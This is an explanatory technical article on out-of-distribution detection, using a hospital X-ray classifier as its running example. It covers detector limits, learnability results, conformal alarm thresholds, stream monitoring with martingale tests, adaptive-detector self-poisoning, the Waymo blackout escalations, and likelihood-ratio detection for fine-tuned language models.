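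The choice did not transfer, however. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a short proof of the underlying problem. Suppose the OOD features have the same covariance Σ as the in-distribution features and differ only by a shift Δ in their mean. For a Mahalanobis detector with a single mean, the AUROC then depends only on the length

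$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert$$

and never on the direction of the shift. An oracle can look along exactly the right direction, but a detector fitted to in-distribution data has no way to find it.

The size of this loss depends on the inputs. Balachandran compared a supervised classifier with the best of several ordinary detectors on images, documents and other text. The difference in AUROC was 0.001 when the familiar inputs were CIFAR-10 objects and the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. It was mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for inputs closer to the training data, and reached 0.29 in the hardest case. These are rough estimates of the limit, because the supervised classifier and some of the detectors used different measurements.

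A large gap between a detector and a supervised classifier can also come from a faulty test. One detector scored 0.326 on office memos that were supposed to be OOD, while the classifier scored 1.000. The original model had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector scored 0.911.

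### Outlier training, ensembles and larger networks

One common remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on a collection of OOD images. The hospital's classifier would learn to assign 33% to each of its three labels. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with outliers from another photograph collection. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The training also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on corrupted or newly collected photographs of the known classes. A hospital that buys a new X-ray machine would therefore be worse off with such a model, even if it caught more hand X-rays.

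Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "anything else" class. It put bottles and cans in that class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This fits Lee and Kang's finding that detectors trained on one kind of outlier do worse on others.

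Ensembles take a different approach by comparing several networks trained on the same data. If every network gives two labels 50% each, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If half the networks are sure of one label and half of the other, the training data did not settle the question. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and it is the remainder when the average uncertainty of the individual networks is subtracted from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction:

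$$I(Y;\Theta) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and Θ stands for the weights, which vary from network to network.

Li and colleagues object that more training data removes the disagreement among the weights, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the in-distribution training set grew. They varied only the final linear layer of a network with three classes, and enough data can determine all the weights of such a layer. The experiment is weaker evidence against full ensembles, because large networks can agree on every training image and still disagree on other inputs. However, they aren't guaranteed to disagree on a particular OOD image.

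Detection improves only slowly with scale. The largest network tested, trained on images from across the internet, still left the oracle with more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle. Among 54 networks, more accurate classifiers generally had better MSP scores, but the pattern became less regular above about 75% accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found a fairly similar pattern within a single architecture. Some of the best networks also had an unfair advantage because they had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. A hospital comparing vendors' detection results should therefore ask what data was used at every stage of a network's training, including the stages before the final one.

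### Why density models can prefer unfamiliar images

A density model avoids the classifier altogether and seems closer to the right question, but its estimate is only one part of the answer. If π is the share of OOD images among all incoming images, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where ID means in-distribution. The model estimates *p*(*x* | ID), but the training data contain no information about *p*(*x* | OOD) or π.

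A more accurate model of the training data can be a worse detector of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement whose mean is 0 on familiar inputs and 2 on OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The exact density of the familiar inputs yields an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A badly wrong density, centred far below zero, yields about 0.92, because it scores higher values as more unusual.

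In this example, the wrong density has the higher AUROC only because the OOD values happen to lie above the familiar ones. If the OOD mean were −2, the wrong density's AUROC would drop to about 0.08, while the exact density's would still be 0.86. Someone who does not know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie therefore has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

The experiments on real images are more worrying. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which generative models rated OOD inputs as more likely than in-distribution ones. One reason is that models trained on raw pixels tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which gives them little information about the objects shown. In their own tests, a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, was very poor at detecting OOD images from Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist. It often rebuilt noisy texture images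 accurately although it had never trained on them, so reconstruction scores can miss such images too.

Density can also mislead for purely mathematical reasons. If 100 independent features are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, almost every vector drawn from this distribution has a length near √100 = 10. The point where all the features are 0 has the highest density, about *e*<sup>50</sup> times that of an ordinary vector, yet in practice no sample falls near it.

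Some researchers therefore measure typicality, meaning whether an input has the properties that most samples share. The all-zero vector is very untypical when judged by its length, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its features, which is close to 0 for ordinary vectors too. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality depends on a subjective choice of property. A hospital could choose sensible properties for known risks such as blank exposures, but it cannot list the right ones for a disease that nobody has described.

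### Two worlds with the same training data

These experiments leave open whether some cleverer method would succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no method can succeed in general if it sees only in-distribution examples. They call detection learnable if some algorithm *A* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

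for every situation *D* under consideration. *S* is a training set of *n* in-distribution examples, *A*(*S*) is the resulting detector, and *R*<sub>D</sub> is its average loss, which counts errors on both kinds of input. The formula subtracts the loss of the best available detector *h*, so the definition does not demand perfection. It demands only that the algorithm approach the best possible result as the training set grows. A parallel definition replaces the loss with the AUROC.

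Suppose the hospital's ordinary X-rays come in three equally common kinds, *a*, *b* and *c*. An unfamiliar disease produces images identical to kind *a* in one scenario and to kind *b* in another. The training data are the same in both scenarios, so any algorithm must produce the same scores.

In the world where the disease looks like *a*, the best detector ranks *a* as most unusual and achieves an AUROC of 5/6 (0.83), counting ties as half. If it ranks *b* next, its AUROC in the other world is 0.50. Giving *a* and *b* the same top score yields 0.67 in both worlds. No ranking reaches 0.83 in both. More training images cannot help, because the training images are the same in both worlds.

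When loss is the measure, a change in the proportion of OOD images is enough to cause the same problem. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 10% of ordinary X-rays and 50% of OOD ones. If 1% of 10,000 images are OOD, accepting every image with the shadow causes 50 errors and rejecting them all causes 990. If half the images are OOD, accepting them causes 2,500 errors and rejecting them causes 500. The training data do not show which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable across all possible situations, for any family with at least two detectors that flag different inputs.

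Individual scores have a related limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 proof by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath that if a score gives the same value to different inputs, some other distribution produces the same scores as the training distribution. The detection rate for that other distribution is no higher than the false-alarm rate. For example, if a score is the same for an X-ray and its mirror image, it cannot detect that a machine is flipping every image left to right.

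Even a perfect observer would make mistakes in these examples with shared images. Fang and colleagues also considered the separate space, in which in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable there if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, so detection is harder.

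### Assumptions that make detection possible

Fang and colleagues also show that, for neural networks in the separate space, detection is learnable with a suitable architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays meet this condition, but a picture of one million pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible versions, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A hospital can't use a guarantee that requires seeing a fair share of them.

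Another condition, compatibility, is more informative. It applies when there are only finitely many possible training distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each training distribution and any small margin ε, there must be one detector *h* that satisfies

$$R^{\text{in}}(h) \le \inf_{h'}R^{\text{in}}(h') + \varepsilon, \qquad R^{\text{out}}(h) \le \inf_{h'}R^{\text{out}}(h') + \varepsilon$$

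for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. In other words, a single detector must be nearly as good as possible on familiar inputs and on all the expected kinds of unfamiliar input. Detection is learnable in this setting exactly when the condition holds, and the excess loss can then shrink almost as fast as 1/√*n*. Choosing the expected kinds is up to people, since the training set cannot do it.

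Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the negative results are partly due to a strict definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, meaning that one sample size must work for every distribution under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may collect as many examples as a particular distribution requires, provided that it eventually stops with a good detector.

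| Assumption about the data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance between in-distribution and OOD inputs | Possible | Possible if the in-distribution region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly within known limits | Possible | Possible with the same limit on width |
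| No overlap, and a convex in-distribution region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the in-distribution data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

"Impossible" here means that no algorithm works in every case that meets the assumption. The relaxed definition alone does not make detection possible, because the result in the first row is still negative. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the earlier result by showing that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. With 10% OOD inputs, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough when a perfect detector exists.

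The positive results come with concrete methods. If OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from the in-distribution region, the detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls of radius τ around the training examples cover more of the region. If the region is convex, the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. This fails if nearly all the data lie on the rim of a circle, because the hull is then a polygon that touches the rim only at training points, so the detector rejects other inputs on the rim. Requiring the data distribution to have a density rules out such cases.

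This answers the objection only partly. It plausibly explains why detectors do well on benchmarks whose OOD images look very different from the in-distribution ones. It helps much less with the cats and dogs, whose features overlap, so no distance τ separates them. Even when such a distance exists, the hospital cannot confirm it from ordinary X-rays, which can reveal false alarms but not misses.

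The number of examples needed is also a problem. If ordinary images were spread evenly over a range of 4τ in each of 100 independent directions, covering them would take at least 2<sup>100</sup> balls, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Real images are far less evenly spread, but nobody knows by how much. Garov and Chaudhuri leave open how their methods relate to the detectors used in practice.

### Flagging likely errors instead

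A different response is to redefine what a detector should detect. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls OOD detection "often a misnomer" because it is generally unclear which distribution an input should be compared with. It proposes defining the task by whether people can rely on the model's prediction and its stated uncertainty, given how the model was trained. Guérin and colleagues likewise want a monitor to flag the model's errors, regardless of which distribution the inputs come from.

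Which detector performs better can depend on the target, meaning which inputs the detectors are supposed to flag. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on gradients. MSP's false-positive rate was 27.54% worse when all ordinary test images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones did. In the usual test, MSP is marked wrong for flagging ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also found that six monitors ranked differently under the two targets.

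The new target also affects how a monitor should be built. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor to a network's training features. When they left out the training images that the network had misclassified, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with no meaningful loss of precision. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra effort.

This reply answers part of Li and colleagues' critique well. Flagging a photograph with several objects no longer counts as a false alarm if the model mislabels it. The critique also counts some harmless misses as failures. In one test, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Logit scores missed at least 95% of the OOD set, SNLI, which contains sentence pairs based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of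 the missed pairs correctly, and flagging those would have been unnecessary.

However, trying to detect the model's errors instead of OOD inputs does not supply the missing information. Every dog that the classifier calls a cat is both an error and an OOD input, and the overlapping features make it hard to detect as either. Zhao's proof about unseen inputs also applies, because a monitor fitted only to the training data cannot identify which of the model's answers on such inputs are errors.

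Detecting only errors is also too narrow a goal for some purposes. Yang and colleagues mention another definition, under which the detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The second half of that definition matters at the hospital, where a classifier intended for adults may read many children's X-rays correctly. A monitor that looks only for errors would let those X-rays through. If the vendor has no evidence that the classifier works for children, the hospital should still send their images to a radiologist, and it can base that decision more directly on the age stored with the image than on any score.

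## Choosing an alarm threshold and watching a stream of inputs

Before the hospital can use the score, someone must decide how high it has to be to set off an alarm. The hospital has plenty of ordinary X-rays but few examples of the unfamiliar ones it will receive, so the usual approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and accept the resulting miss rate.

### Turning scores into alarms

The hospital first sets aside a calibration set of *n* ordinary X-rays that played no part in training, and computes their scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>. For a new image *x*, the conformal p-value is

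$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed this formula for scores that run in the opposite direction.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less. With *n* = 99 calibration images, this means flagging an image when its score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score. With fewer than 19 calibration images, the p-value can't get as low as 0.05, so the alarm never goes off.

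If the new X-ray is ordinary, it comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, and nothing distinguishes it from them. Its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it lands in the top five with probability 5/100. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes alarms rarer. This proof works for any score, even one that is poor at detecting unusual images.

It does assume exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 100 images would not change the joint probability of their scores. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but calibration images from last year's X-ray machine or ten images of the same patient may not. In robots, each step depends on the ones before, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories. The hospital could similarly use one image per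 patient.

The proof doesn't bound the miss rate, because it doesn't involve OOD images. If the score were a random number that ignored the image, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would miss 95% of OOD images.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. As Bates and colleagues explain, the false-alarm rate for one particular set follows a beta distribution if the scores are continuous:

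$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 99 calibration images and a target rate of α = 0.05, the true rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one hospital in forty would have a true rate above 10%. With 1,999 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points. Stricter targets need more data because fewer of the calibration images determine the threshold. Even with 1,600 calibration images, the true rate can easily be 1.5% when the target is 1%.

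*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to fix this by lowering the p-value cutoff until the chance of exceeding the target false-alarm rate is acceptably small. If the hospital accepts a 10% chance of an unlucky calibration set, it needs a cutoff of 0.02 with 99 calibration images. The false-alarm rate then averages only 2%, and the detector misses more OOD images. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers the same kind of guarantee if the calibration set is large enough.

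### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital network processes 10,000 images a day, of which 1% are OOD. Its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses 20% of OOD images, so each day it catches 80 of the 100 OOD images and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are for OOD images. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 19 hours a day.

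The detector's error rates stay the same in the table below, and only the share of OOD images changes.

| OOD share of images | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

This problem doesn't show up in a benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images. If 1% of images are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, with no more misses, for half the alarms to be real.

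The network could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged images. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of *m* images from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

It then flags the *k* images with the smallest p-values. Here *q* is the false discovery rate the network will tolerate. Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q* with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. This guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets.

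The procedure needs a lot of calibration data. Flagging 100 of the 10,000 images with *q* = 0.2 requires p-values of 0.002 or less, which are possible only with at least 499 calibration images. With 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 500 images have that p-value, which would almost never happen on a day with 100 OOD images.

### Tests on batches of images

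Some changes are too small to detect from one image. Suppose ordinary scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new X-ray machine raises every score by 0.5. A threshold set for 5% false alarms now flags only 12.6% of images. But the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift moves it by five standard deviations. Testing a batch of scores together can also reveal a fault that leaves each score ordinary, such as an upload program that keeps resending the same X-ray.

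Two-sample tests compare a recent batch with a reference batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

If 60% of reference scores but only 30% of recent ones lie below some value, *D* is at least 0.3. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the features. It sums the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. MMD can detect a change in the images that doesn't alter the distribution of scores.

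Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran a KS monitor on four classifiers that judge whether text sent to a language model is harmful. With a window of the last 100 scores, the monitor detected 86.8% of shifts, on average about 40 inputs after they began. A detection counted only if a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The task was fairly easy, since most of the shifted streams consisted of harmful prompts and the reference was benign. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated on similar traffic. A hospital would have the same trouble if it calibrated on weekday images and then monitored weekends, when a larger share of patients are emergencies.

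Another way to test a batch is to combine the p-values of its individual images, but this can raise far too many false alarms. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the p-values and assumes they are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new image looks unusual at once. Bates and colleagues showed that for large samples, with three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%. They also give a corrected version of the method.

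### Watching a stream with no fixed end

False alarms accumulate when a batch test is repeated. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on independent batches, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days. Sequential methods are designed for continuous monitoring.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced one of the oldest, CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

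and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose ordinary scores average 0, *k* is 0.5, and a new machine raises the average to 1. Before the change the total keeps falling back towards 0. Afterwards it grows by about 0.5 per image, so a limit of 5 leads to an alarm after roughly ten images. A limit of 10 makes false alarms much rarer but doubles the delay.

Classical theory for such methods controls the average time until a false alarm, and a false alarm still happens eventually. Martingale tests can give a stronger guarantee, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain the idea through a gambler who bets that the scores have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each new image, let *u* be the share of ordinary scores that are no higher than the new one.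 The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

$$1 + \eta\,(u - \tfrac12)$$

where η is the bet, chosen before seeing the image. If nothing has changed, *u* averages 1/2 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, wealth from fair bets ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Otherwise the gambler could make an average profit from fair bets by stopping at that point. For α = 0.05, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20.

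If η = 1 and a new machine produces images with *u* = 0.9, each image multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so the wealth passes 20 after nine images. Making the false-alarm guarantee 50 times stricter (α = 0.001) raises the required wealth to 1,000, which takes 21 images, only 12 more.

A long run of ordinary images before the change makes the detection delay much longer. Repeated fair bets usually lose money, since a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84% of the original sum. With η = 1, a typical gambler's wealth shrinks to about *e*<sup>−45</sup> after 1,000 ordinary images. It would then take about 134 images from the new machine just to get back to 1.

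Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different image and keeps their share in cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the change has only a small share but has lost none of it. If the change comes after *t*<sub>0</sub> images, the expected delay is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha + \ln t_0 + \ln\frac1\Delta\right)$$

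Here Δ is how far the average *u* moves from 1/2, minus a margin for the limited size of the reference set. Halving Δ roughly quadruples the delay. The researchers also prove that the delay must grow with ln *t*<sub>0</sub> for any method with this false-alarm guarantee.

In an experiment on a stream of 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs followed by corrupted ones, with 1,000 reference images and α = 0.05, the method had a median detection delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier martingale test. It detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the earlier test detected none that quickly. The earlier test was faster when the change came after only 125 clean images. Both methods depend on a score that responds to the corruption.

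The choice of reference set also matters. Older martingale tests compare each image with everything seen so far, so images from the new machine gradually join the reference set and start to look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this, but using it repeatedly makes successive results dependent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out the dependence exactly. The *n* reference scores divide the number line into *n* + 1 intervals. If *N*<sub>j</sub> of the previous *t* − 1 scores fell into interval *j*, the next one falls there with probability

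$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

With 99 reference scores, the first new score has a 1/100 probability of exceeding them all. If it does, the probability that the second new score also exceeds all 99 rises to 2/101, because the first result suggests that more of the distribution lies above the highest reference score than expected. Bets based on these probabilities are exactly fair, so the gambler doesn't need a safety margin.

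Kuang and Xia also point out that bets on whether scores have gone up or down can miss some changes. If a machine fault makes some images score higher and others lower, *u* may still average 1/2, and the gambler wins nothing. A second gambler can bet on how far *u* is from 1/2. Splitting the initial wealth equally between the two at most halves the better gambler's winnings, which matters little when wealth grows exponentially.

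### Detectors that learn from the stream

The first alarm about a hospital's new X-ray machine is useful, but further alarms are a nuisance once the hospital has checked the machine. *WATCH* (2025) proposes martingale tests that adapt to mild covariate shift and raise alarms only for harmful changes. Other detectors adapt by storing examples from the stream, usually without anyone checking them.

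Adaptation is appealing because a threshold calibrated on training data can produce too many false alarms on new data. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured 19.4% on new in-distribution data. But Balachandran also found that adaptation can do more damage than a stale threshold.

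The most vulnerable detectors keep a dictionary of supposed OOD examples and give higher scores to inputs that resemble them. After each batch, they add a fixed fraction of the most unusual-looking inputs to the dictionary. If a batch contains only ordinary X-rays, the detector still adds the oddest of them. Similar X-rays then get higher scores and are more likely to be added too.

Balachandran models this loop with the share ρ of dictionary entries that are really in-distribution. The probability that the next entry is wrong was very close to a straight line in the experiments:

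$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

The constant *a* is the error rate with a clean dictionary, and *b* measures how strongly past errors cause new ones. The share stops changing when new entries are wrong as often as old ones, so that *a* + *b*ρ = ρ. For *b* below 1 this gives

$$\rho^* = \min\left(1,\; \frac{a}{1-b}\right)$$

With *a* = 0.05, the dictionary ends up 10% wrong if *b* = 0.5, 50% wrong if *b* = 0.9, and entirely wrong if *b* = 0.95. If *b* is 1 or more, any positive *a* eventually makes the whole dictionary wrong. Balachandran compares *b* to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

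Across 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and documents, *b* ranged from 0.929 to 0.959, so the experiments do not test what happens above the threshold of 1. Even below that threshold, with *a* at about 0.05, the dictionary was predicted to be almost entirely wrong, and in practice more than 90% of its entries were. When OOD inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without adaptation. The drop was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiments with new random seeds.

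Rare OOD inputs made the problem worse, because most batches contained none and every new entry from those batches was wrong. When OOD inputs came in bursts and made up only 1% of the stream, which is close to what a hospital would expect, adaptation harmed the detector in all 96 settings. Detectors that instead store ordinary-looking inputs as in-distribution examples lost only 0.026.

Balachandran's safeguard, WARDEN, breaks the loop by deciding what enters the dictionary using a frozen reserve of in-distribution examples instead of the dictionary itself. With 1,500 reserve examples and batches of 64, a candidate needs a conformal p-value below about 0.006 to enter the dictionary. With 95% probability over the choice of reserve, at most 0.62 in-distribution inputs per batch enter on average, whatever the dictionary already contains. This guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the OOD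 inputs, as long as the in-distribution inputs remain exchangeable with the reserve.

The guarantee is weak when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 of them on average. Even if WARDEN admits them all, the bound allows almost half of the dictionary to be wrong. In the 4,800 main test runs, at most 11.1% of the dictionary was wrong.

WARDEN also gained nothing from its dictionary. At the same false-alarm rate, using the dictionary for decisions lowered the detection rate by a median of 0.11 compared with using the original score alone. A hospital would probably do better to adapt only the threshold, not the stored examples.

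Balachandran proposes a method for that too, called CDC, which needs no labels. Suppose the hospital is confident that at most 2% of its images are OOD and wants at most 5% false alarms. It can set the threshold to flag the top 4.9% of recent images. At least 98 of every 100 images are ordinary, so even if all the flagged images were ordinary, the false-alarm rate would be at most 4.9 out of 98, or 5%. The full method estimates the OOD share from the stream and adds a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 test runs with substantial drift and a 10% false-alarm target, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labelled data achieved. Some loss is unavoidable, because unlabelled data cannot separate drifted ordinary images from OOD images that look like them.

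### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain, so that the hospital shows no machine reading for the image. Abstaining can make the classifier look better than it is. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that refuses every image from a new scanner. It is very accurate on the images it accepts but useless to the clinic that bought the scanner. Anyone who reports accuracy after abstention should therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers.

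A second response is to pass the case to a person. This works well if alarms are rare and independent, but one cause often sets off many alarms at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, so the power cut led to many requests at once. These requests may not be based on an OOD score, but they also pass unusual situations to people.

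Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the confirmation requests came in a spike, and slow responses added to the traffic jams. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for the entire fleet, or roughly one person for every 36 cars. The mobile network also failed, which cut some cars off from the staff.

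GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. People had to remove about 60 cars from the roads by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that companies need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had made them too dependent on one. More staff would have shortened the queue, but cars with no connection needed a fallback that works without a person.

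A new X-ray machine is the hospital's equivalent of the blackout. If it takes 2,000 of the 10,000 daily images and the detector flags half of them, radiologists get about 900 alarms a day on top of the usual 575. The hospital can prepare by setting a limit on alarms per machine. Once a machine exceeds the limit, staff switch off the classifier for that machine, and radiologists read its images without the classifier until someone has tested it on them. This is safe only if the hospital still has enough radiologists to read the images.

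## Unfamiliar inputs to language models and robots

Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot for patients' questions about X-rays. The provider made it by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training the model further on a narrower set of texts. A patient's request for help with a tax return is outside the chatbot's purpose, but it is hard to call OOD in the sense used so far, because the general model's training data probably included thousands of similar questions.

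Language models learn from much of the public web, which makes truly OOD data hard to define, as Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding*. To get a clean case, they trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without typos, then showed it text with typos. Nobody can do this for a commercial model, so researchers define the boundary in other ways. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses the range of requests that the operator wants the system to handle, and *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses typical safe prompts. For robots, a detector can check whether the task is advancing as it does in successful attempts. Each of these boundaries is based on examples that people chose, so it is closer to a validity range than to a training distribution.

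### Perplexity and the likelihood ratio

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the text's likelihood. Perplexity adjusts it for the number of tokens *T*:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Raw likelihood can fail badly when texts differ in length. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a text of 10 tokens has a likelihood of 10<sup>−10</sup> and one of 200 tokens has a likelihood of 10<sup>−200</sup>, but both have a perplexity of 10. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested raw likelihood with long newsgroup posts as in-distribution texts and single sentences from film reviews as OOD. The AUROC was 0.008, so the ranking was almost completely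 reversed. Perplexity removes most of this length effect, but a fluent tax question still has a low perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare the fine-tuned model with its base, the model before fine-tuning:

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Suppose an X-ray question has a log-likelihood of −30 under the base model and −18 under the tuned one, while a tax question has −30 and −31. Subtracting the tuned value from the base value gives scores of −12 and 1, so the tax question is more unusual. Each score is the log of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule, which a density model alone cannot provide. The base model approximates the unknown distribution of OOD inputs, assuming they are ordinary human language.

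On the newsgroup posts, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. On voice-assistant requests, with two kinds held out as OOD, it scored 0.993, compared with 0.912 for raw likelihood. It did worse than raw likelihood on spam text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Spammers misspell words to get past filters, which breaks the assumption that OOD inputs are ordinary language.

The ratio also performs poorly on short questions. When a model tuned for mathematics was tested on detecting general yes-or-no questions, the ratio's AUROC was 0.13. Having the model answer first, then scoring the answer given the question, raised this to 0.75. But for a legal model, the same formula gave 0.13 on such questions, while scoring the answer alone gave 0.89. An operator would need some OOD examples to find out which version works.

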